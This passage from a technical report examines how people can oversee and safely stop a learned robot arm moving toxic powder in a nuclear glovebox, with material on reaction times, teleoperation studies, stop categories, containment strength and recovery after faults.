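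| Watching with the power to stop | The live view | Whether to press stop | From the first visible sign until harm, often under a second |
| Answering calls after a stop | An alert, recent images and the state of the arm | What went wrong and how to recover | Minutes or more, if the stopped state is safe |

One person may switch between several of these modes in an hour. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that an operator can steer directly, guide while it works or leave to run by itself, through one virtual-reality interface. Having all three modes in one interface is convenient, but the operator has to know which is active. Someone who believes the software is keeping a container level may tip it if the automatic leveling has just switched off.

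### How much time a person has

Suppose the arm is 5 centimetres from the glovebox window and moving towards it at 0.25 metres per second. It will reach the window in 0.2 seconds. People need about that long to press a button when a light they are expecting comes on, and a supervisor must first recognise that the movement is wrong. The arm also travels about 4.5 centimetres while it reacts and brakes, so the stop signal would have to arrive within 0.02 seconds, while the arm covers the first half centimetre.

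If an attentive supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice the problem, decide and press the button, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 37.5 centimetres. It needs about 42 centimetres of clear space in total, which is a large part of many gloveboxes. At 5 centimetres per second, it needs only about 8 centimetres. But slowing the arm doesn't help the supervisor recognise the problem, because the arm may pass the window on every trip to the furnace, and a bad movement can look just like a good one until the last moment.

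Even 1.5 seconds is a fast reaction for someone who isn't expecting a failure. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) measured how long people took to react to a coffee-making robot's errors in everyday use. The average was 18.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, so a few reactions must have been very slow. These were ordinary users with little at stake, and a smile or a comment could count as a reaction, so the figure doesn't predict how a trained supervisor would perform. The robot's behaviour after an error is more relevant. In one case it dropped a coffee capsule on the floor, carried out the loading movements without it and brewed plain water. A robot in a glovebox could drop its container and carry on with the next steps in the same way.

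The table shows how much the available time varies between hazards. The figures for tilting are assumptions, and the others come from examples above.

| What goes wrong | Time before harm | What could prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The container slips from the gripper and falls 10 centimetres | 0.14 seconds | Detecting a weak grip earlier |
| The arm heads for the window from 5 centimetres away | 0.2 seconds | An automatic limit |
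| The gripper tilts by 10 degrees a second, and the powder starts to slide at 30 degrees | 3 seconds | An automatic limit, or possibly a person who is already watching |
| The furnace heats by 5 degrees a minute and is 50 degrees below the danger point | 10 minutes | A person who receives an alert |
| The planner chooses the wrong material | Until the step begins | A person who checks the plan |

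*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites an experiment on missed failures and false alarms that suggests a similar division of labour. Automation may handle time-critical failures better, while people should take over in most other cases.

### Steering the arm directly

Teleoperation gives the person the most control, but it is slow and difficult. In *Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations*, Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues (2022) tested seven people at the UKAEA, six of them trained remote-handling operators. Each person moved a probe over a grid of 12 squares to find simulated radioactive contamination, four times by hand in a glovebox and then four times with a robot arm.

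| Average per run | By hand | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 96 seconds | 199 seconds |
| Contaminated squares missed | 0 | 0.42 |
| Clean squares reported as contaminated | 0.75 | 1.82 |

The probe also hit the glovebox floor in significantly more of the runs with the arm, and a single collision can damage or contaminate a real probe. Everyone did the task by hand first and so already knew it when they started using the arm. The order of the tests therefore probably didn't cause the gap.

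Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to poor depth perception, even though the operators had a clear view from half a metre away. An operator in a distant control room would have to judge depth from screens. Five of the seven operators also looked away from the work to check the controls. *Human factors issues in telerobotic decommissioning of legacy nuclear facilities* (Talha, 2019) proposes a camera view that the operator can move around the scene, with the controls turning to match. Talha also found that aptitude for teleoperation varies a lot between people and that simple tests of spatial awareness may predict it.

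The layout of the controls also affects how quickly people can fix faults. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), six people with little experience of teleoperation fixed staged faults in a laboratory. One layout used a single knob for all six directions of movement and rotation, while the other gave two of the rotations their own keys. The separate keys saved an average of 25.6 seconds per task (95% confidence interval 14 to 37 seconds). This is a large effect, 1.6 times the standard deviation of the differences between the two layouts.

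The success rate for lifting a vial out of a tight holder rose from 71% to 86%, but that is only two more successes in 14 runs. Six people are too few to settle which layout is best. Still, changing a few buttons seems to help about as much as some much more complex software might.

### Force feedback and virtual fixtures

An operator who can't judge depth may be able to feel contact instead. With force feedback, motors in the hand controller push against the operator's hand when the robot arm meets resistance. If the container catches on the lip of the furnace, the operator feels it and can stop pushing.

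*Contact Tooling Manipulation Control for Robotic Repair Platform* (Lee and Park, 2024) compares two ways of producing this feeling, in preparation for repairs at the Hanford nuclear site in the United States. One sends the measured contact force straight to the operator's hand. The other makes the controller push harder the further the arm lags behind the position the operator commands.

Lee and Park tested two control methods, one that sent the force directly and one based on position. An operator used each to grind weld metal off a flat block, both with a stiff arm and with one that yields a little on contact. Sending the force directly worked badly with the stiff arm because any contact quickly built up large forces. The position-based method with the stiff arm unexpectedly worked best, but Lee and Park suspected that the block's simple flat shape had made the job easy. They chose the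 yielding arm for later work on welds inside a curved surface.

All of the UKAEA operators whom Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues interviewed considered force feedback useful, and most said they had felt the weight of the probe. However, one wanted more faithful feedback so they could feel the probe touching the surface, which is the contact that matters most in that task. In an earlier surgical experiment that their paper reviews, force feedback reduced the forces the robot applied. It also made trained surgeons faster, but it didn't help novices in the same way.

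Virtual fixtures add forces that don't come from real contact. Software places an invisible surface in the workspace, and the operator feels it through the hand controller or sees it on a screen. It can work like a ruler that guides a pencil, or like a wall. In a simple design, the wall pushes back in proportion to how far the operator has gone past it:

$$F = k\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance past the surface and $k$ is the stiffness that the engineers choose. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, going 2 centimetres too far produces a push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. A determined operator can overcome that, so the glovebox would still need a safety filter or a fixed limit to protect the window.

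In a test by Lee and Park, a flat virtual surface over a flat block let the operator keep the grinder on a very precise path. They point out that this depends on placing the surface perfectly. If the surface is 3 centimetres out of position, the operator feels a wall in empty space, or feels nothing while the container approaches the real furnace lip. Virtual fixtures therefore suit things that stay in place, such as the furnace mouth, better than movable objects, which a camera or a person has to find first.

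### Sharing the work with software

In shared control, the operator and the software steer the arm at the same time. Abi-Farraj, Pacchierotti and Robuffo Giordano designed a version for nuclear waste in which an algorithm controls some of the arm's movements to help with grasping, and the operator steers the rest while feeling forces through the controller. In the glovebox, software could keep the container upright while the operator chose a route around the clutter. This split makes sense because software can correct a tilt in milliseconds, and the operator probably knows better what the clutter is.

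In supervised autonomy, the person chooses the task and watches while the software does all the steering. *Towards Advanced Robotic Manipulations for Nuclear Decommissioning* (Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2017), a study led by the University of Birmingham, compared this with direct teleoperation. Ten people who had never used the equipment did two tasks while watching camera screens.

The easier task was to press three buttons in order with the robot's tool. Participants succeeded in 95% of runs in quiet conditions and 87% with loud recordings of industrial noise. The noisy runs came last, so practice may have hidden part of the noise's effect. Participants reported that intermittent sounds were especially distracting, which matters when choosing alarm sounds for someone steering an arm.

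The harder task was to stack three wooden cubes, each 4 centimetres wide, with the noise playing. Each person tried three times, and 74% of the runs succeeded. Many participants struggled to match the different camera views, which led to collisions. On a standard workload questionnaire, mental demand averaged 71.5, compared with 57.5 for the buttons.

In the semi-autonomous version, a person used a mouse to mark a cube in the camera image. The software then tracked the cube, moved the arm to it, gripped it, placed it on the stack and waited for the next instruction. Stacking all three cubes took 49.3 seconds on average, faster than the novices, and there were no collisions in ten runs. Two of the runs failed because the software lost track of a cube.

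The success rates, 80% and 74%, are too close to separate with so few runs. The clearer benefits are speed and the lack of collisions, but the test conditions favoured the software. It knew the size of the cubes and where to stack them, the lighting was steady, and the human competitors were beginners. The software also used conventional vision rather than a learned controller. Marturi and colleagues measured how well it stacked cubes, not whether a supervisor would have noticed the two failures in time.

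*From Surgical Procedures to Glovebox Processing* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents SART-NGP, the closest design to the glovebox example. It is a semi-autonomous framework for nuclear gloveboxes that borrows from surgical robotics. The person gives high-level instructions through a simulator-based interface, and the robot carries them out with an adjustable amount of autonomy. An interface like this could let the supervisor preview a movement before any powder was at risk. SART-NGP is so far a proof of concept, and the paper leaves implementation and evaluation in a real facility to future work, so the expected gains in safety and efficiency are still design goals.

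### Approving each step

Adelard lists three main factors that determine how much human oversight an AI system needs, and all three apply to the glovebox:

- **Criticality:** Oversight should be proportionate to the harm that a failure could do and to how well the rest of the system tolerates it. Carrying an open container of toxic powder needs more oversight than returning an empty one.
- **Autonomy:** The more the system does by itself, the harder it is for people to detect and control its failures. Engineers may have to reduce its autonomy until people have enough control.
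- **Interface:** People can only oversee what they can find out about. The interface includes logs and written procedures as well as the screen.

Adelard distinguishes three levels of oversight. With a "human in command", the system acts only on request and only on the specified task. With a "human in the loop", a person mediates all or key decisions. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person supervises and intervenes when necessary. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic option for nuclear work, and suggests a human in command for more critical tasks or while a site introduces a new system.

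Approving steps is the clearest example of a human in the loop. Its great advantage over watching is that the robot waits while the person thinks. This works only if the steps are large enough. Approving every plan from a controller that replans every half second would take 120 approvals a minute, but a trip from the balance to the furnace has perhaps six steps that a person could sensibly approve.

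Even six approvals per trip may be too many. At ten trips a day, the supervisor approves 60 steps, almost all of them correct, and may soon start clicking without looking. The AutoLabs expert overlooked missing settings with only a handful of experiments to check. It is probably better to ask for approval once or twice per trip, before steps that are hard to undo, such as putting the container into a hot furnace. The screen could show the measured weight next to the recorded one, so the supervisor has something specific to compare.

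A supervisor's approval can't catch an error that looks right. Adelard warns that a wrong but plausible output is hard to tell from a correct one. A container with the wrong label is a good example.

Supervisors will sometimes suspect a problem before they can explain it. Adelard treats this suspicion as a separate stage from confirming an error, and wants operators to challenge the system even when an investigation may find nothing wrong. Managers can discourage these challenges without meaning to. If every stop leads to an hour of paperwork, supervisors will wait until they are sure, and the powder may spill before they act.

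### Watching for rare failures

People are bad at watching reliable robots. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. If a robot makes one dangerous error a week, its supervisor may watch for 40 hours to see a single error, which may last less than a second.

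Supervisors may also miss more failures when a controller is usually reliable. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* describes automation complacency, in which people expect a system to work without knowing whether it will. In flight-simulation experiments in the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had other tasks to do at the same time missed more failures in a consistently reliable automated system than in one whose reliability varied. This difference did not appear when monitoring was their only task. A glovebox supervisor who also answers email and fills in logs is therefore at particular risk of missing failures. The experiments didn't involve robots, and they don't show how quickly attention would fade at a glovebox.

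Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel the robot eventually failed, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new destination.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who tended to wait until close to the point where the robot had failed. The experienced users knew how the robot tended to behave and gave it time to recover. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing that the other factors didn't explain, and the choice of tunnel for about 31%. The evidence for expertise is weaker than it looks, because only five participants were experienced and the analysis seems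 to treat the 108 interventions as if they came from 108 different people.

Waiting for the robot to recover was often reasonable in a tunnel, where a stuck robot loses only time, but it would be a bad habit near a hot furnace. Someone who has seen the arm recover from a poor grip 50 times has good reason to expect it to recover again, but the next failure could spill the powder. The supervisor should therefore follow written conditions for stopping the arm, such as any contact between the container and another object, rather than judge by what the robot can usually handle.

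The robot's interface also affects what supervisors notice. *Attune* (2026) reviews research on remote operators, who may watch camera feeds for long periods or respond only to alerts. It reports that badly designed interfaces can overload them and draw their attention to the wrong place. For example, a large animated view of the arm's plan might distract a supervisor from a small trail of powder in the corner of the camera image.

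### Taking over after a stop

A supervisor who answers a call has more time than one who is watching, but knows less about what has just happened. Before touching the controls, they need to know what the robot was trying to do, what it is holding and why it stopped. Adelard recommends that the system keep logs, show recent changes and use the same terms as its operators.

The physical part can be difficult. In Wu and colleagues' other experiment, eight people steered an arm around obstacles and lined up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half of the participants' first two attempts succeeded, and most failures came from overextending the arm or moving it into positions where it becomes hard to control. Participants had been concentrating on speed and avoiding collisions. By the sixth attempt, everyone succeeded.

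They then watched demonstrations of two suggested routes and tried to copy them. Average times fell from 77 seconds to about 40, but these runs came last, so practice probably explains part of the improvement. Some failures returned when they first tried to copy a route. Guidance that supervisors first see in an emergency could therefore make things worse, so they should practise with it beforehand.

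In this experiment, the participants already knew their task and nothing dangerous was in the gripper. A glovebox supervisor might need two minutes to arrive, three to understand the problem, and another one or two to steer the arm. That fits within the furnace's ten minutes if everything goes well, but leaves little time for a second attempt.

Taking control can cause an accident. Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues saw a robot arm drop suddenly when operators engaged the hand controller, sometimes far enough to hit the glovebox floor. They suspect that the arm's weight compensation worked poorly with the 0.9-kilogram probe in an awkward position. If the gripper were holding an open container of powder, the same drop could spill it. Engineers should test the handover with realistic loads and make the arm hold its position until the hand controller matches it. The supervisor could then start by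 moving the arm a few millimetres upwards, away from anything the container might hit.

### One supervisor and several robots

If robots call for help only occasionally, one person could supervise several. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) bases this argument on task times from JET, a former fusion experiment in Britain where operators installed components by teleoperation. Running a bolt took a median of 163 to 240 seconds, depending on the operator's experience. About 30% of the total time went on unplanned actions, mostly because of small misalignments, and individual delays lasted from 12 seconds to over 10 minutes. If robots did the routine part, a person would in principle be needed only for the rest.

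The difficulty is that two robots may need help at once. Suppose each robot needs a person for a fixed share of the time, independently of the others. If there are $n$ robots and the share is $p$, the chance that at least one other robot also needs help when a particular robot calls is

$$1 - (1-p)^{n-1}$$

| Share of time each robot needs help | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
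| 5% | 5% | 14% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 52% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 92% |

At the JET figure of 30%, one person could hardly look after two robots without frequent delays. At 5%, four robots might be manageable if each can wait safely for ten minutes or more. The calculation is optimistic because robots in the same building share power, networks and software. A power cut or a faulty update could make all four need help at once, and the supervisor would then need a rule for which to help first.

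Supervising several robots also rules out some of the other roles. Nobody can reliably watch four live views for a slipping container, and a person teleoperating one arm can't be the safeguard for the other three. A safety case that relies on a supervisor's response should state how many robots that person is responsible for.

### Keeping the skill to take over

Supervisors get less practice at taking over as the robot gets better. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* describes a vicious cycle in which people gradually lose the skills they need to take over. If a robot needs a manual rescue once a month and six supervisors share the shifts, each supervisor steers the arm about twice a year, usually in a situation the robot has already failed to handle.

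Practice improves teleoperation. *Factors Influencing Operator Expertise in Bilateral Telerobotic Operations* compared UKAEA staff with about nine months of teleoperation experience to staff with about five years. The more experienced group worked faster and made fewer errors. The early failures in the obstacle experiment by Wu and colleagues suggest that a supervisor might also fail if their first attempt in months is a real emergency, although they would presumably regain some of the skill faster than beginners learned it.

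Adelard argues that operators need to be able, in a sense, to do the AI's task themselves, with conventional tools if necessary. Part of the reason is that someone who has carried powder through a cluttered glovebox knows what a poor grip looks like. A site could have each supervisor do a few transfers a week by teleoperation, using a harmless powder in a mock-up. It could also record these sessions as new demonstrations for training the controller.

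More practice won't make up for bad equipment. The UKAEA operators in the contamination search were already trained, and their performance didn't improve steadily over their four runs with the arm.

### Constant watching or calls after a stop

The best argument for having a person watch the robot constantly is that people can notice problems nobody planned for. A runtime monitor may have no category for a frayed cable or a strange colour in the powder, while an experienced operator might stop the job at once. A person who has been watching also knows what led up to the failure, which shortens the handover. And if a supervisor comes only when the robot signals a problem, no one will respond to the problems it fails to detect.

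Constant watching does not protect against the fastest hazards, and a supervisor's attention fades over a long shift. Constant watching can also make a system less safe if engineers use the supervisor's presence to justify leaving out an automatic limit. Calling a supervisor after the robot has stopped avoids these problems and gives the supervisor time to think, so it should be the norm for most of the robot's work.

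A site can still use human attention where it is most useful. If a trip with an open container takes one minute and there are ten trips a day, a supervisor has to watch for only ten minutes in total, in short periods when they know something could go wrong. They can also inspect the glovebox after each trip, so that a spill the monitor missed doesn't go unnoticed until the next day. For the rest of the shift, the robot can alert them when it needs help. The supervisor still can't catch a falling container while watching, so the automatic limits have to be good enough on their own.

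Having the arm stop and then call a supervisor works only if the arm can wait safely until someone responds. It can't wait safely while its container is in the mouth of a hot furnace.

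## Stopping safely, containing a release and recovering

An emergency stop usually cuts the power, which doesn't always make a robot arm safe. An arm without brakes goes limp and may tip its container as it sinks, while one with brakes freezes in place, even if the container is over heat. Techman Robot, which makes robot arms, warns in a safety manual that an emergency stop also cuts power to the gripper, which may then drop the workpiece.

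The usual remedy is a gripper that holds without power. *Tools/workpieces*, a section of an industrial robot manual, requires grippers to keep hold of workpieces during a power failure and recommends a manual release. The EU machinery regulation similarly requires that lifting machinery not drop its load unexpectedly when the power fails. A spring-closed gripper can meet both requirements, but in a glovebox the manual release also has to work for someone wearing thick gloves.

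### Three ways to stop the arm

The IEC 60204-1 standard defines three stop categories, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for its arms. The last two columns apply these categories to the glovebox.

| Category | What happens | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The stop doesn't depend on the software that moves the arm | The jolt may spill the powder |
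| 1 | The arm slows down under control, then the power goes off | The stop is gentler | The arm can't move away from heat afterwards |
| 2 | The arm slows down under control and the power stays on | The arm can still retreat or lower the container | A control fault could make it move again |

Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that inertia keeps the joints turning in a category 0 stop, so the brakes have to engage as the power goes off. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path. Universal Robots' *Glossary* contrasts this with a category 1 stop, in which the arm stays on its path.

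If the brakes stop an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second in 0.05 seconds, the arm travels only 0.6 centimetres, but the powder it carries behaves as if the container had been tilted by 27 degrees. A controlled stop over 0.3 seconds takes about 3.8 centimetres and is equivalent to a tilt of 5 degrees. For a powder that starts to slide at 30 degrees, the abrupt stop leaves a margin of only 3 degrees. At twice the speed, stopping in the same 0.05 seconds would be equivalent to a tilt of about 45 degrees, and the powder would slide.

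Universal Robots' arms make a category 0 stop when they exceed a safety limit. A safety filter should therefore slow the arm well before it reaches a fixed limit, or the stop meant to protect the window could cause a spill.

An emergency stop generally has to be category 0 or 1. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, the standard allows exceptions when keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and a monitor checks that the robot stays still. In the glovebox, category 2 seems best for routine stops, such as those after an alert. Category 1 suits the emergency button in most positions, and category 0 is the last resort if the controls have failed.

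### Choosing a safe state for each phase

The right place for the arm to stop depends on where it is in the trip from the balance to the furnace. For each phase, engineers can work out in advance what the arm should do if it loses its cameras, its link to the supervisor or its power. The table assumes that the joints have brakes and that a spring holds the gripper closed.

| Phase | Safe state | If the cameras or the link fail | If the power fails |
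|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the container | Arm still, gripper empty | The arm stops where it is | The brakes hold the arm |
| Lifting the container | Container back on the balance | The arm lowers it slowly until the wrist sensor detects contact | The brakes and spring hold it above the balance |
| Carrying the container | Container upright on a tray or the balance | The arm retraces its path to the balance | The brakes and spring hold it upright |
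| Entering the furnace | Container on the stand outside | The arm backs out the way it came in | The heater goes off and the arm backs out on battery power |
| Leaving the furnace | Arm outside, door shut, heater off | The arm finishes withdrawing | The heater goes off and the arm withdraws on battery power |

An arm can retrace its path without cameras because its joints have position sensors. The path was clear a few seconds earlier, but a tool may have fallen across it since, so the arm should move slowly and stop on contact.

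To detect a lost link, engineers use a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop if no message arrives within a set time. They have to store the instructions for the arm's retreat next to the arm, not on the computer that runs the learned controller, because one crash there could disable both the controller and the retreat.

The battery can be small, because an arm that draws 200 watts uses 6 kilojoules in a 30-second retreat, roughly a tenth of the energy in a phone battery. But loading the furnace cold would be simpler. If the furnace stays below the powder's danger temperature until the arm has left and the door has closed, the arm can stop anywhere on its route without overheating the powder. The furnace would then have to cool between batches, but for toxic powder the delay is probably acceptable.

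### When the robot has legs

Brakes can hold a fixed arm still without power, but a walking robot has to keep balancing. Cutting its power mid-step makes it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". For comparison, the paper uses a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two monitored switches cut the power. The switches' estimated rate of dangerous failures is 1.45 per billion hours, or one in nearly 80,000 years. In a humanoid, balancing software has to do the switches' part in the stop, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software.

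Ding and colleagues cut the communication link to a Unitree G1 humanoid in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. A stop during handling may also leave the object in an unknown position, which matters more for a dish of powder than for the small cube in their demonstration.

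Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on what it is doing when the command arrives. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a fixed fallback controller, if it took over immediately, would bring the robot to a stable standing pose without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limit.

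Finding the answer on a physical robot would mean letting it fall over, so they used simulation:

1. They recorded the robot as it took an object from a cart, walked to another area and put the object down.
2. They loaded single moments from the recordings into a simulator and started the fallback controller.
3. They labelled a moment safe if the simulated robot reached the standing pose, and unsafe if it fell or hit something.
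4. They trained the network, found where it made the largest errors, and took more moments from similar parts of new recordings. Then they repeated the process.

The dangerous mistake is a false-safe error, in which the monitor classifies an unsafe moment as safe. In simulation, the false-safe rate fell from 30.0% of unsafe moments for the first version to 12.1% after 17 rounds. A monitor trained on about as many evenly spaced moments had a rate of 21.7%, but its data came from 30 recordings instead of 54, so some of the difference may reflect the variety of the data rather than better sampling. With evenly spaced moments from 54 recordings, the rate was 10.8%, but this took 71% more labels.

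The monitor's accuracy also depended on floor friction. When the simulated friction was higher than usual, false-safe errors rose to 25.3%, because the robot's feet gripped the floor and it tipped over them as it braked.

Sun and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that their monitor can meet SIL 2 requirements. A stricter threshold brought false-safe errors below 1%, but it also made the monitor reject 38% of safe moments, and the test took place in simulation. On recordings from the physical robot, false-safe errors were 5.9%, which would fit SIL 1 at best. A safety integrity level also requires much more than accuracy on a test set.

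The physical test covered only five new recordings, and its labels still came from simulated stops. Sun and colleagues do not report checking the predictions against emergency stops on the physical robot, and they leave the logic for triggering a stop to future work.

Most of the simulated failures happened when the robot's upper body hit something as it moved into its standing pose. A fixed arm retreating through a cluttered glovebox could have the same problem. Engineers could use the same labelling method by simulating the retreat from many points on the route, although loose powder is harder to simulate than a collision.

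*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) also addresses what to do when a stop would probably fail. The system attempts a stop only if two learned estimates both predict success for five readings in a row. Otherwise, it damps the joints so that the robot falls more gently. In simulation, the system wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed (3.9%), compared with 114 when it used a single reading of both estimates.

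The system also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked. If every rejection ends in a fall, the robot falls 2,288 times in the test, compared with 797 times if it always tries to stop. The extra falls can be worth accepting when a controlled fall does much less damage than an uncontrolled one. For a robot with an open container of powder, both kinds of fall cause a spill, so always trying to stop would be better.

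Long and colleagues made 150 attempts on a physical robot, 30 for each of five movements. The robot failed in 28 of the 30 attempts at the hardest movement, and in one to three of the 30 attempts at each of the three easiest. However, they hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the failures from the estimates they were testing. Until there is better evidence, a walking robot should carry toxic powder only in a sealed container that can survive a fall.

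### Containment that works without detection

Every stop depends on a person or a device detecting a problem, but a glovebox wall keeps powder in even if nobody has noticed the spill. A lid is the smallest form of containment. If the arm can put one on the container before leaving the balance, most bumps and abrupt stops become much less serious.

Glovebox walls were usually designed for human hands, and a robot arm can be stronger. Wallwork and Ross (2019), in *Robotics Safety Philosophy*, describe an arm for gloveboxes at AWE, the UK's nuclear weapons organisation. It can lift 14 kilograms, so it can push with at least 137 newtons. If it can do this at its full reach of 82 centimetres, the same joint torque could produce about 275 newtons at half that distance.

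Gloves withstand much less. Korinko and Breakiron (2012), in *Glovebox Glove Characterization Summary*, measured puncture resistance per unit of thickness. Multiplying their figures by the thickness gives roughly 13 to 30 newtons for butyl gloves and 50 for a thin polyurethane one. The arm can therefore push with about three to ten times the force that punctures these gloves in the test. A rounded elbow would have to push harder to make a hole because it spreads the force, but the arm may be holding a tool that concentrates it, such as a spatula. Even the collision limit in Bricher and Müller's tests, equivalent to 40 newtons half a metre from a joint, would be too high to protect a butyl glove from a sharp tool.

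The force of an impact adds to the motors' push. A mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and dividing this by its stopping distance gives the average impact force. The table assumes an effective moving mass of 10 kilograms, a window that deflects by 1 millimetre and a glove that stretches by 5 centimetres.

| Speed | Impact energy | Average force on the window | Average force on the glove |
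|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm/s | 0.01 joules | 13 newtons | 0.3 newtons |
| 25 cm/s | 0.31 joules | 313 newtons | 6 newtons |
| 50 cm/s | 1.25 joules | 1,250 newtons | 25 newtons |
| 100 cm/s | 5 joules | 5,000 newtons | 100 newtons |

The speed cap mainly protects the window, because at 25 centimetres a second the impact threatens it more than the motors' push does. The force cap mainly protects the glove, for which the push is the larger threat. A centimetre of soft padding on the elbow would cut the average force on the window roughly tenfold.

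The window seal needs a separate check. If the glovebox is 50 pascals below room pressure, air pressure pushes a window of 0.6 square metres inwards with a force of 30 newtons. An arm pushing outwards with 137 newtons overcomes this, so the clamps have to keep the seal closed. The strength of an old pane with fine cracks is hard to calculate.

In 2023, two UK regulators, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, examined the problem with industry experts in a regulatory sandbox, an exercise to explore how a new technology could gain acceptance. Their *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* identifies the main engineering change that autonomous operation would need as replacing the glovebox design with containment that can withstand every postulated fault force from the arm. The group also discussed using a weaker arm and designs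 that prevent the arm from hitting the containment. Its conclusions are not formal regulatory positions, but stronger containment makes sense because its strength doesn't depend on how often the learned controller makes mistakes.

Stronger containment is easiest to provide in a new facility. An existing glovebox could have a guard rail in front of the window and rigid covers over its glove ports, which an interlock keeps shut while the arm has power. A weaker arm is attractive if the container is light. Holding half a kilogram takes only 5 newtons, so an arm that could push with at most 10 newtons would be below even the lowest butyl figure. But the motors also have to support the arm's own weight, so an arm this weak would need springs or counterweights, and it couldn't unscrew a stuck lid.

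The arm that Sellafield tested in two gloveboxes maintained full containment, according to World Nuclear News' *Robotic arm retrofitted to old glovebox at Sellafield*. But the arm was under remote control, so the trial provides little evidence about the worst forces a faulty learned controller could produce.

Distance protects people if containment fails. Wallwork and Ross estimate that, without other protection, a worker at the glovebox could receive 20 to 350 millisieverts from breathing in a release, or 18,800 if an explosion breaks the containment. They list no dose from either event for an operator in a remote control room. They therefore want the area around the glovebox empty whenever the arm handles significant amounts of fissile material, and they treat the robot's speed and force limits only as extra protection.

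### Diagnosing the fault and restarting

*Physical AI* distinguishes reaching a safe state, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming the task. Setting the container on a tray achieves a safe state, but the supervisor still has to find out whether any powder is missing, whether the grip was sound and whether the furnace is ready. The supervisor can check for missing powder with the balance, which easily measures a loss of a few grams that the wrist sensor would miss.

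The sandbox group recommended that the system enter a safe state automatically and give the operator enough time to choose between reassessment, recovery and maintenance. A quick reboot can undermine that choice because it clears the software's memory without changing anything in the glovebox. The program may then record the gripper as empty while the gripper is still holding the container. The program should save the logs before restarting, then treat every recorded position as unknown until a sensor or a person has confirmed it.

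Clearing a fault must not start the robot. The US workplace safety regulator OSHA describes an accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The sensor began working again, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker. Wiping a glovebox window could similarly restore a camera's view while someone's hands are in the gloves. In Ding and colleagues' system, a stop lasts until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged it on a screen, which is a good model for the glovebox.

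Switching the power on must not cause movement either. OSHA describes another case in which a worker accidentally operated a power switch and the robot struck a colleague who was servicing it. Before maintenance, workers should lock the energy supply in the off position so that nobody else can restore it.

Some arms also move during startup. Techman Robot's manual describes a calibration in which every joint moves, and the company tells users to leave at least 5 degrees of clear space. If the gripper is 82 centimetres from the base, a 5-degree turn at the base would move it about 7 centimetres. The same turn at the wrist would tilt the container. Techman Robot also tells users to remove the load before recovering from an emergency stop. In the glovebox, this means first taking the container out of the gripper, with a tray underneath in case it slips.

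After a deliberate restart, the arm should make its first movements slowly and under the supervisor's control, before the learned controller takes over again.

### Retrieving and disposing of a failed robot

If the arm won't restart, the first task is to retrieve the container it is holding. *Developing Glovebox Robotics to Meet the National Robot Safety Standard*, from a 1991 project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, lists ready retrieval of nuclear material among its safety requirements. Once the arm has no power, someone may be able to release the gripper by hand through the gloves, or a second arm could take the container. Releasing the joint brakes to push the arm aside is risky while it is still holding powder, because an unpowered arm may sag under its own weight, as Techman Robot warns.

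The arm then has to be removed. *The requirements and implementation of dynamically-deployed robotic systems* describes inserting two arms through glove ports and a larger one through a transfer port. The arms could come out through the same ports, but a robot that folds to fit through a port may fail while extended. Each joint therefore needs a brake release that people can reach, and a 30-kilogram arm needs a hoist or a way to be taken apart. Wallwork and Ross expect remote operation to have a large effect on maintenance, which engineers have to plan for in the design.

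Enclosing a robot arm in a containment sleeve can make the arm cleaner to remove. In 2023, Sellafield showed that it could fit a sleeved arm to a glovebox, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Robotic arm passes glovebox test at Sellafield*. If the sleeve stays intact, most of the contamination remains on its outer surface and the arm may be reusable. But sharp objects can puncture a sleeve, just as they can a glove, so workers have to inspect the sleeve and check the arm for contamination before taking the arm out.

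If the arm has no sleeve, powder can get into its joints, cable channels and cooling vents, where wiping won't remove it. The sandbox group listed decontaminating robots and finding suitable waste routes as challenges, and noted that safety-related parts such as cameras need a system for replacing them. Before installing the arm, a site should plan for these problems and find out whether the manufacturer will accept a contaminated joint for repair. If it won't, engineers will have to diagnose the fault from the logs and whatever tests they can do inside the glovebox.

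## How much protection the layers give together

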